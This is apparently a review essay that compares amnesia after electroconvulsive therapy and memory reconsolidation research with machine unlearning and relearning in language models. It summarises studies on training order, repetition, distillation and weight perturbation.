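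However, the surveys cover individual experiences that group averages can hide and losses that a six-topic interview could easily miss. The evidence supports lasting memory loss in at least some patients, especially after bilateral treatment, but doesn't allow a reliable estimate of how far back the loss extends.

### Two explanations of the gradient

The standard account explains the gradient by systems consolidation, in which the brain reorganises how it stores a memory. Older memories are safer because they can survive without the hippocampus, while recent ones still depend on it. Squire adds that the hippocampus has a very low seizure threshold, so ECT probably affects it strongly. The theory of complementary learning systems gives a reason why the cortex would take over storage slowly.

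Multiple-trace theory offers another explanation. Each time someone recalls an event, the hippocampus stores a further trace of it, so older memories tend to have more traces. Suppose ECT leaves each trace usable with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $m$ traces remains usable is then

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

If $q$ is 0.4, a memory with one trace has a 40% chance of remaining accessible, while a memory with five traces has a 92% chance. Old memories are more likely to remain accessible in this example only because the person has recalled them more often.

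If someone loses the hippocampus completely, the standard account predicts that old memories will survive. The multiple-trace account predicts that general knowledge can survive in the cortex, but that detailed memories of personal events will suffer whatever their age. Two patients with damage to both medial temporal lobes, H.M. and W.R., fit the multiple-trace account. They kept much of their general knowledge but were severely impaired at re-experiencing personal events from any period, with no temporal gradient. Supporters of the standard account reply that other patients do show a gradient, and that damage outside the hippocampus could explain why some do not.

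The ECT results cannot settle this dispute. A seizure disrupts the hippocampus without removing it, and it also affects the cortex. The plot of a television programme is closer to general knowledge than to a relived personal event, so both theories allow memory for old programmes to survive. Memory for most of the forgotten programmes came back, so any explanation of the 1975 gradient has to cover lost access as well as lost storage.

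### The most recent training can be the slowest to unlearn

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite of the ECT gradient when they varied training order in language models. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, they fine-tuned each of five models on four datasets, one after another. Three of the datasets taught general instruction-following, facts about TOFU's invented authors, and mathematical reasoning, always in that order. The fourth taught the model to refuse unsafe requests, and they placed it first, second, third or last. They then used the same procedure in every case to unlearn the refusals.

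Their forget score is the fall in the average log probability of 21 ways of refusing, so a higher score means faster removal. The table gives the scores after one pass of gradient ascent through the refusal data.

| Position of refusal training | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
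| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

In the smallest Llama model, unlearning made the refusals about 2,700 times less probable when the model had learned them first, but only 1.2 times less probable when it had learned them last. The last position also gave the lowest score in all five models with NPO and in three of the five with SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect.

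Among the first three positions, the oldest training was sometimes the easiest to remove and sometimes the hardest, so ease of removal did not increase steadily with age. It depended most on whether the model had trained on anything else between learning the refusals and unlearning them. Later training may already have weakened the refusals or moved the weights to a point where the refusals were easier to remove.

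Another possible reason is that gradient ascent starts slowly when a model is very confident. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the next token of a refusal, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to that token's score is $1-p$, which is a hundred times smaller when $p$ is 0.999 than when it is 0.9. A model fresh from refusal training is likely to have the higher $p$. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues found that two Llama models with almost identical initial predictions still diverged during unlearning.

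They also proved that order can matter in a linear model. Two such models that train on the same datasets in opposite orders generally end with different weights. If the initial difference is $\Delta\theta_0$, then after $t$ steps of gradient ascent on $k$ examples with inputs $X_U$, it has become

$$\Delta\theta_t = \left(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U\right)^t \Delta\theta_0.$$

The part of the difference between the two models that lies along the forget-set inputs grows exponentially. If it grew 10% per step, it would be 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models therefore cannot both stay close to a single model retrained without the forget set. This result limits any method that uses only gradients from the forget set and ignores the model's training history. It does not apply to methods that also train on the retain set, or predict which order will make removal slowest.

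Training order also affected how thoroughly the model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two differently worded answers to each unsafe request, along with a refusal, in six different orders. They then unlearned one answer. Only the targeted wording became less probable in four of the orders, while both wordings did in the other two. A developer who tested only the targeted wording could therefore mistake the suppression of that wording for broader forgetting.

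The contrast with ECT may arise partly because a seizure, unlike unlearning, doesn't target particular memories. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits is a closer parallel to ECT because it disturbs the whole network. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, rounding largely reversed the most recent change, the unlearning itself, and left much of the older knowledge in place. This resembles the temporal gradient in ECT amnesia, but a likely reason is that the unlearning had changed the weights only slightly, not that it was recent.

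### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge

Comparisons between pretraining and fine-tuning seem to support the idea that older learning resists removal. In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images and text. In one experiment, they fine-tuned it on 100 invented people and then made it unlearn 50 of them. In another, they made it unlearn 20 celebrities it had learned about in pretraining.

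Accuracy on the targeted people fell in both cases. The main difference was the damage to the model's other abilities. Unlearning the invented people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10%, whereas unlearning the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that pretraining had connected the celebrities to many other things the model had learned.

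However, the two experiments differed in other ways. For the invented people, the researchers made all the changes through LoRA adapters, which may have protected the model's general abilities, but they do not describe using adapters for the celebrities. The model that unlearned the celebrities also lost 90% of its general ability, so its forgetting was hardly selective.

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) paired real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, then used NPO to unlearn both members of each pair under identical settings. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed during the first pass through the forget set, while knowledge from pretraining declined much more slowly.

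The fine-tuned facts were also the newer ones, so the recency effect alone would have predicted the opposite. Some other difference between pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge must have outweighed it. Chew and colleagues propose entanglement, meaning that pretrained facts share weights with a great deal of other useful knowledge. They support this with a theorem about the cost of forgetting. If the score on the targeted knowledge has to fall by $\gamma$, the score on other knowledge must fall by at least

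$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}.$$

Let $K$ be the most that the target score can change per unit of movement in the weights, so changing the score by $\gamma$ requires moving them at least $\gamma/K$. Let $\mu$ measure how sharply the other score curves downwards as the weights move away from their starting point, and let $\varepsilon_0$ limit how much it could improve at first. Substituting the distance $\gamma/K$ into these limits gives the bound. When the second term is small, forgetting twice as much makes the minimum drop in the other score about four times as large.

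For fine-tuned facts, the theorem gives a minimum cost of zero, because a developer could restore the weights from before fine-tuning. But doing so would also remove everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, including any facts the developer wanted to keep.

The result for pretrained facts depends on the assumption that moving the weights far enough always harms other knowledge. It shows what follows if facts are entangled in this way, but not how entangled real facts are. Chew and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the harm can be small. When they used SCRUB to unlearn real people and things from Qwen3-VL, accuracy on one kind of question about new images of the targets fell from 88.8% to 3.1%, while accuracy on the same kind of question about retained subjects fell only from 86.7% to 84.1%. But the model still answered 41.2% of the corresponding text-only questions about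 the targets correctly, down from 86.3%, so SCRUB had broken the link between the images and the knowledge more thoroughly than it had removed the knowledge.

### Repetition

Pretrained facts are also likely to have appeared in training far more often than facts from a short round of fine-tuning. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested the effect of repetition separately in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, and showed the models those about one group of people ten times as often as the rest. The biographies appeared in random order throughout training, so the frequent facts were no older than the rare ones.

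The researchers then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about where people worked. In the smallest model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when given the beginning of a biography to continue, the model still supplied the employer about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent group, a difference the questions alone would have hidden. In larger models, the gap between answering questions and completing biographies was wider, so low accuracy on the questions was an even poorer guide to what the model had kept.

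Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared close together in that text. The frequent facts were at least 100 times as common as the rare ones. During unlearning, the model stopped giving the answers to rare facts sooner than the answers to frequent ones. It sometimes stopped giving the answer to a frequent fact but, when shown that answer, could still judge it to be true almost as well as before.

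The OLMo result may not reflect frequency alone, because well-known capitals are also connected to many other facts. The invented biographies avoid this problem because each person's details were chosen at random, but they do not isolate repetition completely. The frequent biographies also appeared in more varied wording, which may have given the model more routes to the same fact. Similarly, the multiple-trace account of old memories holds that each further encounter with an event leaves another way to recall it.

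### What "older" means for a network

The studies vary different things, and only one of them comes close to varying a single cause.

| Comparison | Main difference | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Position within fine-tuning | The amount and kind of later training |
| Krishnan and colleagues, small models | Repetition | Variety of wording |
| Krishnan and colleagues, OLMo | Frequency | Connections to other facts |
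| Kawakami and colleagues | Pretraining or fine-tuning | Age, repetition, entanglement and possibly the use of adapters |
| Chew and colleagues | Pretraining or fine-tuning | Age, repetition and entanglement |

Age alone cannot protect knowledge in a network from removal. A brain can strengthen a memory during sleep or through recall, but a stored model has no such process, so only later training can make a fact harder or easier to remove. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, later training usually made the refusals easier to remove. It might have had the opposite effect if the later data had repeated the refusals, as pretraining text repeats common facts.

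Repetition is the best-supported cause of resistance, because Krishnan and colleagues varied it while keeping age and training stage the same. Entanglement is also plausible, but the comparisons between pretraining and fine-tuning do not separate it from repetition or show that pretraining creates a special kind of memory. A stronger test would add the same invented facts at different points in pretraining, and separately vary how often each fact appears and how many other facts depend on it.

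### Resistance to removal and later return

These experiments on networks measure how quickly or completely unlearning works, but they do not test what returns afterwards. The ECT results show why that needs a separate test. ECT impaired memories of both recent television programmes and the admission day, but patients later remembered the programmes, while much of the admission day stayed lost. Similarly, a fact that is easy to suppress in a network could also be easy to restore, and one that is slow to remove could be lost permanently.

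In Deeb and Roger's held-out tests, facts from pretraining came back almost completely after all three unlearning methods, while the invented birth years from fine-tuning largely returned after RMU but not after the other two. This fits the idea that pretrained knowledge is harder to erase, but the two kinds of fact probably also differed in how often they were repeated and how they connected to other knowledge, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of age.

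An experiment that did so would first make the model unlearn early and late facts until it answered both equally badly. It would then retrain the model on some facts from each group and test it on the others, alongside a control model that had never learned any of them. If the early facts came back more completely even though both groups had appeared equally often, in equally varied wording and with equally many connections, that would be evidence that early training leaves a more durable trace. The researchers would also have to keep the amount of training between learning and unlearning the same for both groups, or show that it made no difference, because Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this interval can change how a model unlearns.

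## Does reactivating a memory make it erasable?

In the tests on television programmes, ECT mostly spared older memories. Reconsolidation theory predicts an exception. It holds that recalling an old memory makes it unstable for a few hours, so a seizure during those hours should damage it much as it damages a new one. The theory also suggests that unlearning might remove old knowledge more thoroughly if developers first activated that knowledge in the right way.

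### From seizures to blocked proteins

In 1968 Misanin, Miller and Lewis taught thirsty rats that a tone preceded a shock. Frightened rats drink less, so the experimenters used drinking to measure the memory. A day later they played the tone again and immediately gave the rats electroconvulsive shock (ECS). The rats lost their fear as thoroughly as if the ECS had followed the original learning (Elsey, Van Ast and Kindt, 2018, *Human memory reconsolidation*). ECS without the tone had no effect.

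Dawson and McGaugh could not reproduce this result in 1969. According to National Geographic's *Shocking Memories Away*, the sceptics dominated the field for decades. Yet most of the early evidence supported the result. *Electroconvulsive Shock Does Not Impair the Reconsolidation of Cued and Contextual Pavlovian Threat Memory* (Elahi, Hong and Ploski, 2020) lists six earlier rodent studies of ECS after a reminder, five of which found amnesia.

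Interest revived in 2000, when Nader, Schafe and LeDoux replaced the seizure with a drug. They played rats a tone that had predicted a shock, then injected anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, into the amygdala, a region involved in learned fear. The rats still feared the tone four hours later but showed amnesia at a later test. Schafe and LeDoux had already found that the same drug prevented a lasting fear memory if they gave it shortly after the first learning, but not six hours after. Recall therefore seemed to return an established memory to something like its original fragile state. Researchers usually estimate that this state lasts no more than six hours.

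Elsey and colleagues set out four results that an experiment should produce if it has disrupted reconsolidation:

- The treatment impairs memory only in combination with a reminder.
- It works within a few hours of the reminder but not later.
- It affects the recalled memory and spares others.
- The memory is intact shortly after the treatment and impaired at a later test.

The first of these is a statistical interaction. Let $M_{R,T}$ be the memory score, with $R=1$ if there was a reminder and $T=1$ if there was a treatment. The interaction is

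$$I = (M_{1,1}-M_{1,0})-(M_{0,1}-M_{0,0}),$$

the effect of the treatment on recalled memories minus its effect on memories left alone. It should be clearly negative.

### Which memories become unstable

A reminder does not always make a memory vulnerable. Researchers have proposed that old memories and strongly trained memories resist this effect, and that a reminder works only if something about it is surprising.

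The evidence on how a memory's age affects its vulnerability is inconsistent. *Appraising reconsolidation theory and its empirical validation* (Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten, 2022) cites one experiment in which memories were vulnerable 3 days after training but not 7, another in which the limit fell between 7 and 14 days, and a third in which it fell between 21 and 56. Nader and colleagues found no difference between 1 and 14 days. The evidence on memory strength is just as inconsistent. One laboratory gave mice a 0.8-milliamp shock to create a strong memory that resisted change, while another used two shocks of 0.75 milliamps to create a weak one.

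Surprise is supposed to matter because reconsolidation is thought to update memories that have proved wrong. A single tone without the expected shock should therefore open the memory to change, but a long series of such tones should produce ordinary extinction instead. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022), Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues tried to repeat their own laboratory's experiment on this point. They gave people a reminder with no surprise, one surprise or several, followed by propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline. This time they found no sign of disrupted reconsolidation after a single surprise, although they caution that the results are not straightforward to interpret.

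These limits also make the theory hard to test. Nobody can measure surprise directly or state in advance how much is enough. When a treatment fails, a researcher can always conclude that the memory was too old or too strong, or that the reminder was too predictable. Schroyens and colleagues argue that this flexibility has made reconsolidation theory almost impossible to refute.

### Seizures after recall in patients

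In 1976 Rubin described 28 patients with obsessions, compulsions, delusions or hallucinations who brought on their symptoms and then received ECT while awake. They reportedly improved, some for up to ten years. But in a more controlled study the same year, Squire, Slater and Chace had depressed patients reactivate recent or remote memories before ECT, and found that this did not cause amnesia for those memories.

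The strongest evidence that ECT can disrupt a recalled memory came from Marijn Kroes and colleagues (2014). They showed depressed patients two narrated slide shows, one about a boy whose feet were severed in a car accident and one about a woman attacked in an alley. A week later, as a reminder of one story, the patients saw part of its opening picture and answered questions about it. Two groups then received ECT under anaesthesia. One took a multiple-choice test on both stories about 90 minutes later, and the other took it the next day. A third group had the reminder but no ECT.

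Reports differ on how many patients were in the study. Nature News' *Zapping the brain can help to spot-clean nasty memories* (2013) and a summary from NEJM give 42, while National Geographic and the Science Media Centre give 39. Both figures would be correct if 42 patients took part and the analysis left out three, but none of these reports explains the difference.

National Geographic gives these scores, on questions with four options:

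| Group | Story recalled before treatment | Other story |
|---|---|---|
| No ECT | About 50% | 40% |
| ECT, tested the next day | 25% | 35% |

ECT thus lowered the score by about 25 percentage points for the recalled story and 5 for the other, an interaction of about −20 points. Patients tested after 90 minutes remembered both stories equally well. The experiment produced three of the four results that Elsey and colleagues require. It did not test for the remaining one, because no group received ECT several hours after the reminder, when the window should have closed.

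A score at chance also doesn't prove that the memory was erased, because the patients might still have shown savings, meaning they would relearn the material faster than they first learned it. In Science News' *Bad memories fade with a short jolt*, the neuroscientist Daniela Schiller said nobody knew how long the effect would last or whether it would extend to everyday memories.

She also raised the possibility that the anaesthetic contributed. Later work makes this a serious concern for some anaesthetics. *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans* reports a similar but slightly weaker effect, without any seizure, in patients who were tested with the same two-story design and sedated with propofol for an endoscopy. However, Kroes and colleagues used a different anaesthetic, etomidate. *Propofol Modulates Fear Memory Reconsolidation by Inhibiting D2 Receptor‐Expressing Neurons*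 reports that mice given propofol after a reminder later froze less than mice given saline or etomidate. This makes etomidate a less likely explanation for the amnesia in Kroes's patients, but only a group given etomidate without ECT could rule it out.

Evidence about patients' own memories is weaker. *The influence of electroconvulsive therapy on reconsolidation of autobiographical memories* (Wiedemann, Trumm and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 38 patients who took a memory interview before and after a course of ECT. Scores fell from 61.9 to 60.4 out of 71 in the 19 patients interviewed the day before their first treatment, and rose from 63.0 to 65.4 in the 19 matched patients interviewed at least two days before theirs.

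Wiedemann and colleagues suggest that the interview made the first group's memories vulnerable. But a day is much longer than the usual six-hour window, and the patients were not randomly assigned to these intervals. Ordinary consolidation could also explain much of the difference. The interview gave every patient practice at recalling the answers, and a seizure the next day may have interfered with what they had just practised. Wiedemann and colleagues also mention this possibility.

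### A treatment that did not help

If ECT weakens recalled memories, recalling distressing ones first might make it a better treatment for depression. Scheepens, van Waarde and colleagues (2020) tested this in a randomised trial at three Dutch hospitals, reported in *Effectiveness of Emotional Memory Reactivation vs Control Memory Reactivation Before Electroconvulsive Therapy*. A psychologist helped each patient in the experimental group write accounts of three events connected with their most damaging beliefs about themselves. About ten minutes before each ECT session, an assistant read one account aloud for about three minutes. Control patients heard about sleep, exercise and substance use instead.

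| Outcome | Emotional memory | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 32 | 34 |
| Average depression score after ECT | 14.9 | 14.6 |
| Remission | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Average number of treatments | 15.6 | 14.9 |
| Relapse among patients who responded | 4 of 13 | 7 of 15 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The trial had stopped early, with 72 patients instead of the planned 98, and could reliably detect only a rise in remission of at least about 29 percentage points. It is therefore weaker evidence against a modest benefit than against a large one. It also measured depression rather than memory for the events, so those memories could have faded without the patients feeling better.

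Scheepens and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. The beliefs may have dated from adolescence, the reminders may have contained nothing new, and the ten-minute delay may have been too long. Any of these could be right, but they could have been offered whatever memory the trial had chosen, and Schroyens and colleagues warn about explanations of this kind.

Results for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) are mixed. *Traumatic memory retrieval followed by electroconvulsive therapy as a treatment for posttraumatic stress disorder* (2023) was a pilot study of 14 patients. Symptoms improved more when ECT followed recall of the trauma than when it followed recall of a neutral memory. Wiedemann and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2021 in which recall before ECT had no effect on symptoms.

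### The rat experiment repeated

Elahi and colleagues tested this again in rats, expecting ECS to disrupt the reactivated memory. They paired a tone with a mild shock once, to create a weak memory that should be easy to disrupt. The next day they played the tone in a different chamber and gave ECS immediately, 30 minutes later or an hour later, while a control group received no current. A day after that, all the groups froze about equally at the tone, among both the 24 males and the 38 females.

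They then tried a procedure closer to the 1968 one, with a shorter tone and ECS immediately after it, and again found no amnesia. ECS also did not weaken rats' fear of the chamber where they had received the shock. In one of these experiments, male rats given ECS immediately or after half an hour froze more than the controls, but a follow-up did not reproduce the difference.

The only sign of an effect was that rats given ECS after each of four daily extinction sessions seemed to lose their fear more slowly than controls, although a comparison across all the days found no significant difference. If the effect is real, ECS disrupted the extinction learning and spared the old fear memory, the opposite of what a therapist would want.

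These experiments do not fully contradict those of 1968. The earlier rats received ECS inside the testing box, and the experimenters measured drinking, not freezing. Elahi and colleagues also had no group that received anisomycin in the brain, a treatment that had worked in their laboratory before. Without such a group, we cannot tell whether the reminder failed to make the memory unstable or the seizure failed to disrupt it. But they tested several delays, both sexes and two kinds of fear, so an effect that requires more specific conditions would have little practical use.

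### Replication and retrieval

Similar problems affect treatments other than seizures. Schroyens and colleagues list failures to repeat well-known results with drugs, new learning and extinction, along with signs that journals publish too few negative findings. They also cite a review of 168 human studies, none of which met all the proposed criteria for showing reconsolidation. *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning* (van Schie, van Veen and colleagues, 2017) reports an attempted replication with 96 participants, which did not confirm that learning new pictures after a reminder changes memory for old ones.

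Results for a method called retrieval-extinction have been especially inconsistent. The experimenter gives one reminder and, about ten minutes later, begins a full course of extinction. The harmless outcome is then supposed to become part of the original memory instead of forming a separate one that can fade. In 2010 Schiller and colleagues reported that this prevented the return of fear in people, whereas extinction six hours after the reminder did not. Elsey and colleagues review many later experiments, only some of which found the advantage. Schroyens and colleagues failed to reproduce it, and also report flawed data processing in a highly influential study in the field.

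Even if the effect is reliable, it could be a failure of retrieval rather than erasure. In *Post Traumatic Stress Disorder and Substance Use Disorder as Two Pathologies*, Gisquet-Verrier and Le Dorze (2019) argue that an active memory can be modified but not erased. They propose that the bodily state produced by the treatment becomes part of the memory, so recall fails when that state is absent, as in one explanation of the drugged mice's amnesia. They cite cases in which amnesia disappeared after a second dose of the treatment, after a reminder, or by itself.

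This account might also explain the delay in Kroes and colleagues' results. Ninety minutes after a seizure, patients may still have been in something like the state that had become part of the memory, but by the next day they were not. Reconsolidation theory attributes the delay to a gradual failure to store the memory again. Testing patients shortly after their next ECT session could help distinguish the two explanations, because if memory of the recalled story returned, it had never been erased.

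The evidence makes it plausible that recall sometimes makes a memory open to change, but it does not show that a seizure after recall reliably erases an old memory. The most favourable human result involved memory for a story learned only a week earlier.

### Activation without a window

Answering a prompt leaves a language model's weights unchanged, and any training step can alter them, whatever text the model has just processed. An ordinary network therefore has no period after recall when a memory is easier to erase. If a developer prompts a model about one story and then adds random noise to its weights, the noise does the same damage as it would have done without the prompt. So $M_{1,T}=M_{0,T}$ with or without noise, and the interaction $I$ is exactly zero.

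Gradient-based unlearning also has no need for a separate reminder, because it activates its target at every step. To calculate the gradient, the training program must run text from the forget set through the model. If $h$ is the input to one layer and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output, the layer's weights change by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\delta\,h^\top.$$

Weights whose input is zero do not change during training, so activation helps determine which weights change. But activation does not make those weights easier to change afterwards, or speed up training in directions where it is slow.

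Surprise has a closer counterpart in unlearning, because training a confident model on a wrong answer changes it much faster at first than gradient ascent on the correct answer does. Gradient ascent lowers the correct token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Training on a wrong answer lowers the score in proportion to $p$, which is about a thousand times as much when $p$ is 0.999.

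However, faster change does not mean more thorough removal. In Deeb and Roger's held-out tests, pretrained facts largely came back even after training on wrong answers, so the training had changed the model's answers without erasing the underlying information.

### Narrow and wide activation

How much of a fact unlearning reaches depends on which inputs activate it. The update above changes the layer's output for a different input $h'$ by

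$$\Delta W\,h' = -\eta\,\delta\,(h\cdot h').$$

Suppose two questions have the same answer, and their input vectors have length 1 and an overlap $h\cdot h'$ of 0.6. If a developer unlearns only the first question until the answer's score falls by 1, its score for the second question falls by only 0.6. Unlearning both questions together can lower both scores by 1.

This may be why one model that had unlearned material in English could still produce it in Hindi script. It also fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that varying the wording of the forget set more stopped one kind of retraining from bringing names back. Wider activation can damage more of the knowledge that developers want to keep, because each added input overlaps with other material. In Yoon and colleagues' study, however, the more varied wording reduced this damage.

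A brain may not need such complete cues. In Kroes and colleagues' experiment, part of one picture and some questions were enough to reduce next-day memory for the story to chance. The patients presumably filled in much of the story themselves. A language model can also generate more details from a short prompt, but an unlearning step on that prompt affects those details only to the extent that their inputs overlap with the training inputs.

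Developers could imitate the proposed window more literally by using gradients on the forget set to find the weights that most affect the target, then adding noise to those weights alone. The gradients would take the place of the reminder by selecting what to disrupt, and the noise would take the place of the seizure. As a control, developers could add the same amount of noise to an equal number of randomly chosen weights and run a held-out recovery test on both models. Since each weight helps store many facts, the model might also lose a lot of other knowledge.

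### An unlearning method inspired by memory research

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, connect unlearning with reconsolidation. They describe their principle as inspired by a "blur + reinforce" process in memory suppression, in which a person weakens the influence of one memory while strengthening others. Their examples include repeatedly stopping oneself from recalling something, following an instruction to forget a list, and retrieval-extinction.

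Their method for removing particular training examples looks for a model that minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,C(Y;S)+\lambda\,I(S';Z).$$

$C(Y;S)$ is the penalty for poor performance when the model's output is $S$ and the target is $Y$. $Z$ labels the source of an example as either the retain set alone or a mixture of the retain and forget sets. $I(S';Z)$ is the information that $S'$, the object an auditor examines, contains about that source. If this is zero, the auditor could not tell the two sources apart. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between hiding the source and performing well.

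The method resembles reconsolidation in its intended result, which is that an old association has less distinctive influence on behaviour while useful knowledge remains. However, the objective does not make a stored memory temporarily unstable, and there is no waiting period in which the memory becomes stable again. The objective's two terms act together as the model trains. The method's mathematical guarantees therefore do not depend on whether retrieval-extinction works in people.

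Those guarantees also differ from erasure in the brain. Xu and Strohmer designed their criterion so that an auditor can check it using the model's observable outputs and the original data, without training a comparison model. This is a practical advantage, but the weights can still retain information about the forget set when the outputs reveal nothing about it. Xu and Strohmer describe several of the psychological procedures as making memories less accessible, and an inaccessible memory may still return.

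## What makes removal last

Xu and Strohmer's guarantees concern a model's outputs, and most unlearning methods also train a model only until its outputs look right. If removed behaviour returns because a trace survives in the weights, these methods should fail when someone retrains the model. Methods that destroy the trace, or prevent it from forming, should hold up better. Researchers have tried four such methods: copying the model's behaviour into a fresh network, moving the weights far from their old values, keeping the material out of training, and storing it in weights they can later delete. The standard of comparison is again the never-taught control.

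### Same outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether correct outputs are enough. They trained a small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone, which served as the never-taught control for Korean. They then used distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs, to make the bilingual model imitate the control on text in both languages. For each next token, the student minimises the KL divergence

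$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly, and in this experiment it fell close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly.

Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They repeated this at ten learning rates and at each step used the result that was best for the attacker. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the control. A third model, which had started from random weights and copied the same teacher, learned it at nearly the same speed as the control. The results were similar when the goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

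This test uses Ebbinghaus's savings measure and includes a baseline that studies of language models usually lack. All three models behaved alike before retraining, so the difference in retraining speed must come from a difference in their weights that did not show in their outputs.

Developers rarely have a never-taught teacher, so Lee and colleagues also used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. The student started from random weights and learned only from the teacher's outputs, so it could not acquire knowledge that never affected those outputs. They tested teachers unlearned with RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens. Each student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as the never-taught model.

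The benefit was smallest for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was poor to begin with. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and only 62% of the other problems, compared with 80%.

Distillation into a randomly initialised network takes about as much compute as pretraining again. But it needs far less labelling than filtering does, because the unlearning step used labelled examples equal to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

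### Noise, computing time and robustness

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues started the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. If $\theta_u$ is the unlearned weights and $N$ a set of random ones, the student begins at

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N.$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. Distillation then trains the student until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set. This method is called UNDO.

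They measured robustness by how far UNDO closed the gap between ordinary unlearning and perfect filtering. If $P$ is a model's performance in the relearning test, then

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

More damage made the model more robust but also made the repair take longer. For Korean, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped noticeably, and robustness rose roughly in line with computing time. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60–80% of the computing time.

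Shrinking the weights mattered more than the amount of noise, and it worked even without noise. Shrinking alone destroys no information, because multiplying every weight by the same constant would restore the network. When no noise is added, the lasting removal must therefore come from the repair, which rebuilds the network to match outputs that contain almost no Korean.

The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model from Google. Shrinking its weights by a quarter and then distilling slowed relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

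### Moving the weights far away

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, worked with image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. Their main forget set held 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Triantafillou and colleagues give a formal measure of how much a correct label depends on training on the example itself, the memorization score of example $i$:

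$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

An example's memorisation score is the chance that a model labels it correctly after training on it, minus the chance when only that example is missing from the training data. Siddiqui and colleagues chose unusual pictures because ordinary ones score near zero, so researchers would learn little if the ordinary ones returned after unlearning.

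A classifier retrained without the 500 pictures labelled slightly fewer than half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods brought the original classifier down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned classifiers on the retain set alone, and their accuracy on the 500 pictures rose to nearly 100%. The classifier retrained without those pictures stayed near 50% after the same training, so the retain set could not have taught the missing labels.

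The recovery was weaker when the retain set was replaced with pictures the classifier had never seen. Free-lunch learning may explain this, because it depends on retraining associations the network once learned and has partly lost.

The methods that failed this test had left the weights close to their original values. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance as $\lVert\theta_u-\theta_0\rVert_2$, the square root of the summed squared changes, and designed methods to increase it. One adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Another directly rewards distance while training on the retain set. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, even when the retraining data included up to 100 of the forgotten pictures. But the most resistant classifiers were also the least accurate on ordinary test images.

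A network can also relearn slowly because it has become hard to train, even if the old knowledge is still there. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly mixes a model's weights with random ones, partly to raise the network's condition number. A high condition number means that training makes much slower progress in some directions than in others, which could slow relearning. Researchers could check whether the network has become hard to train by measuring how quickly it learns something new and unrelated.

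### Which weights move

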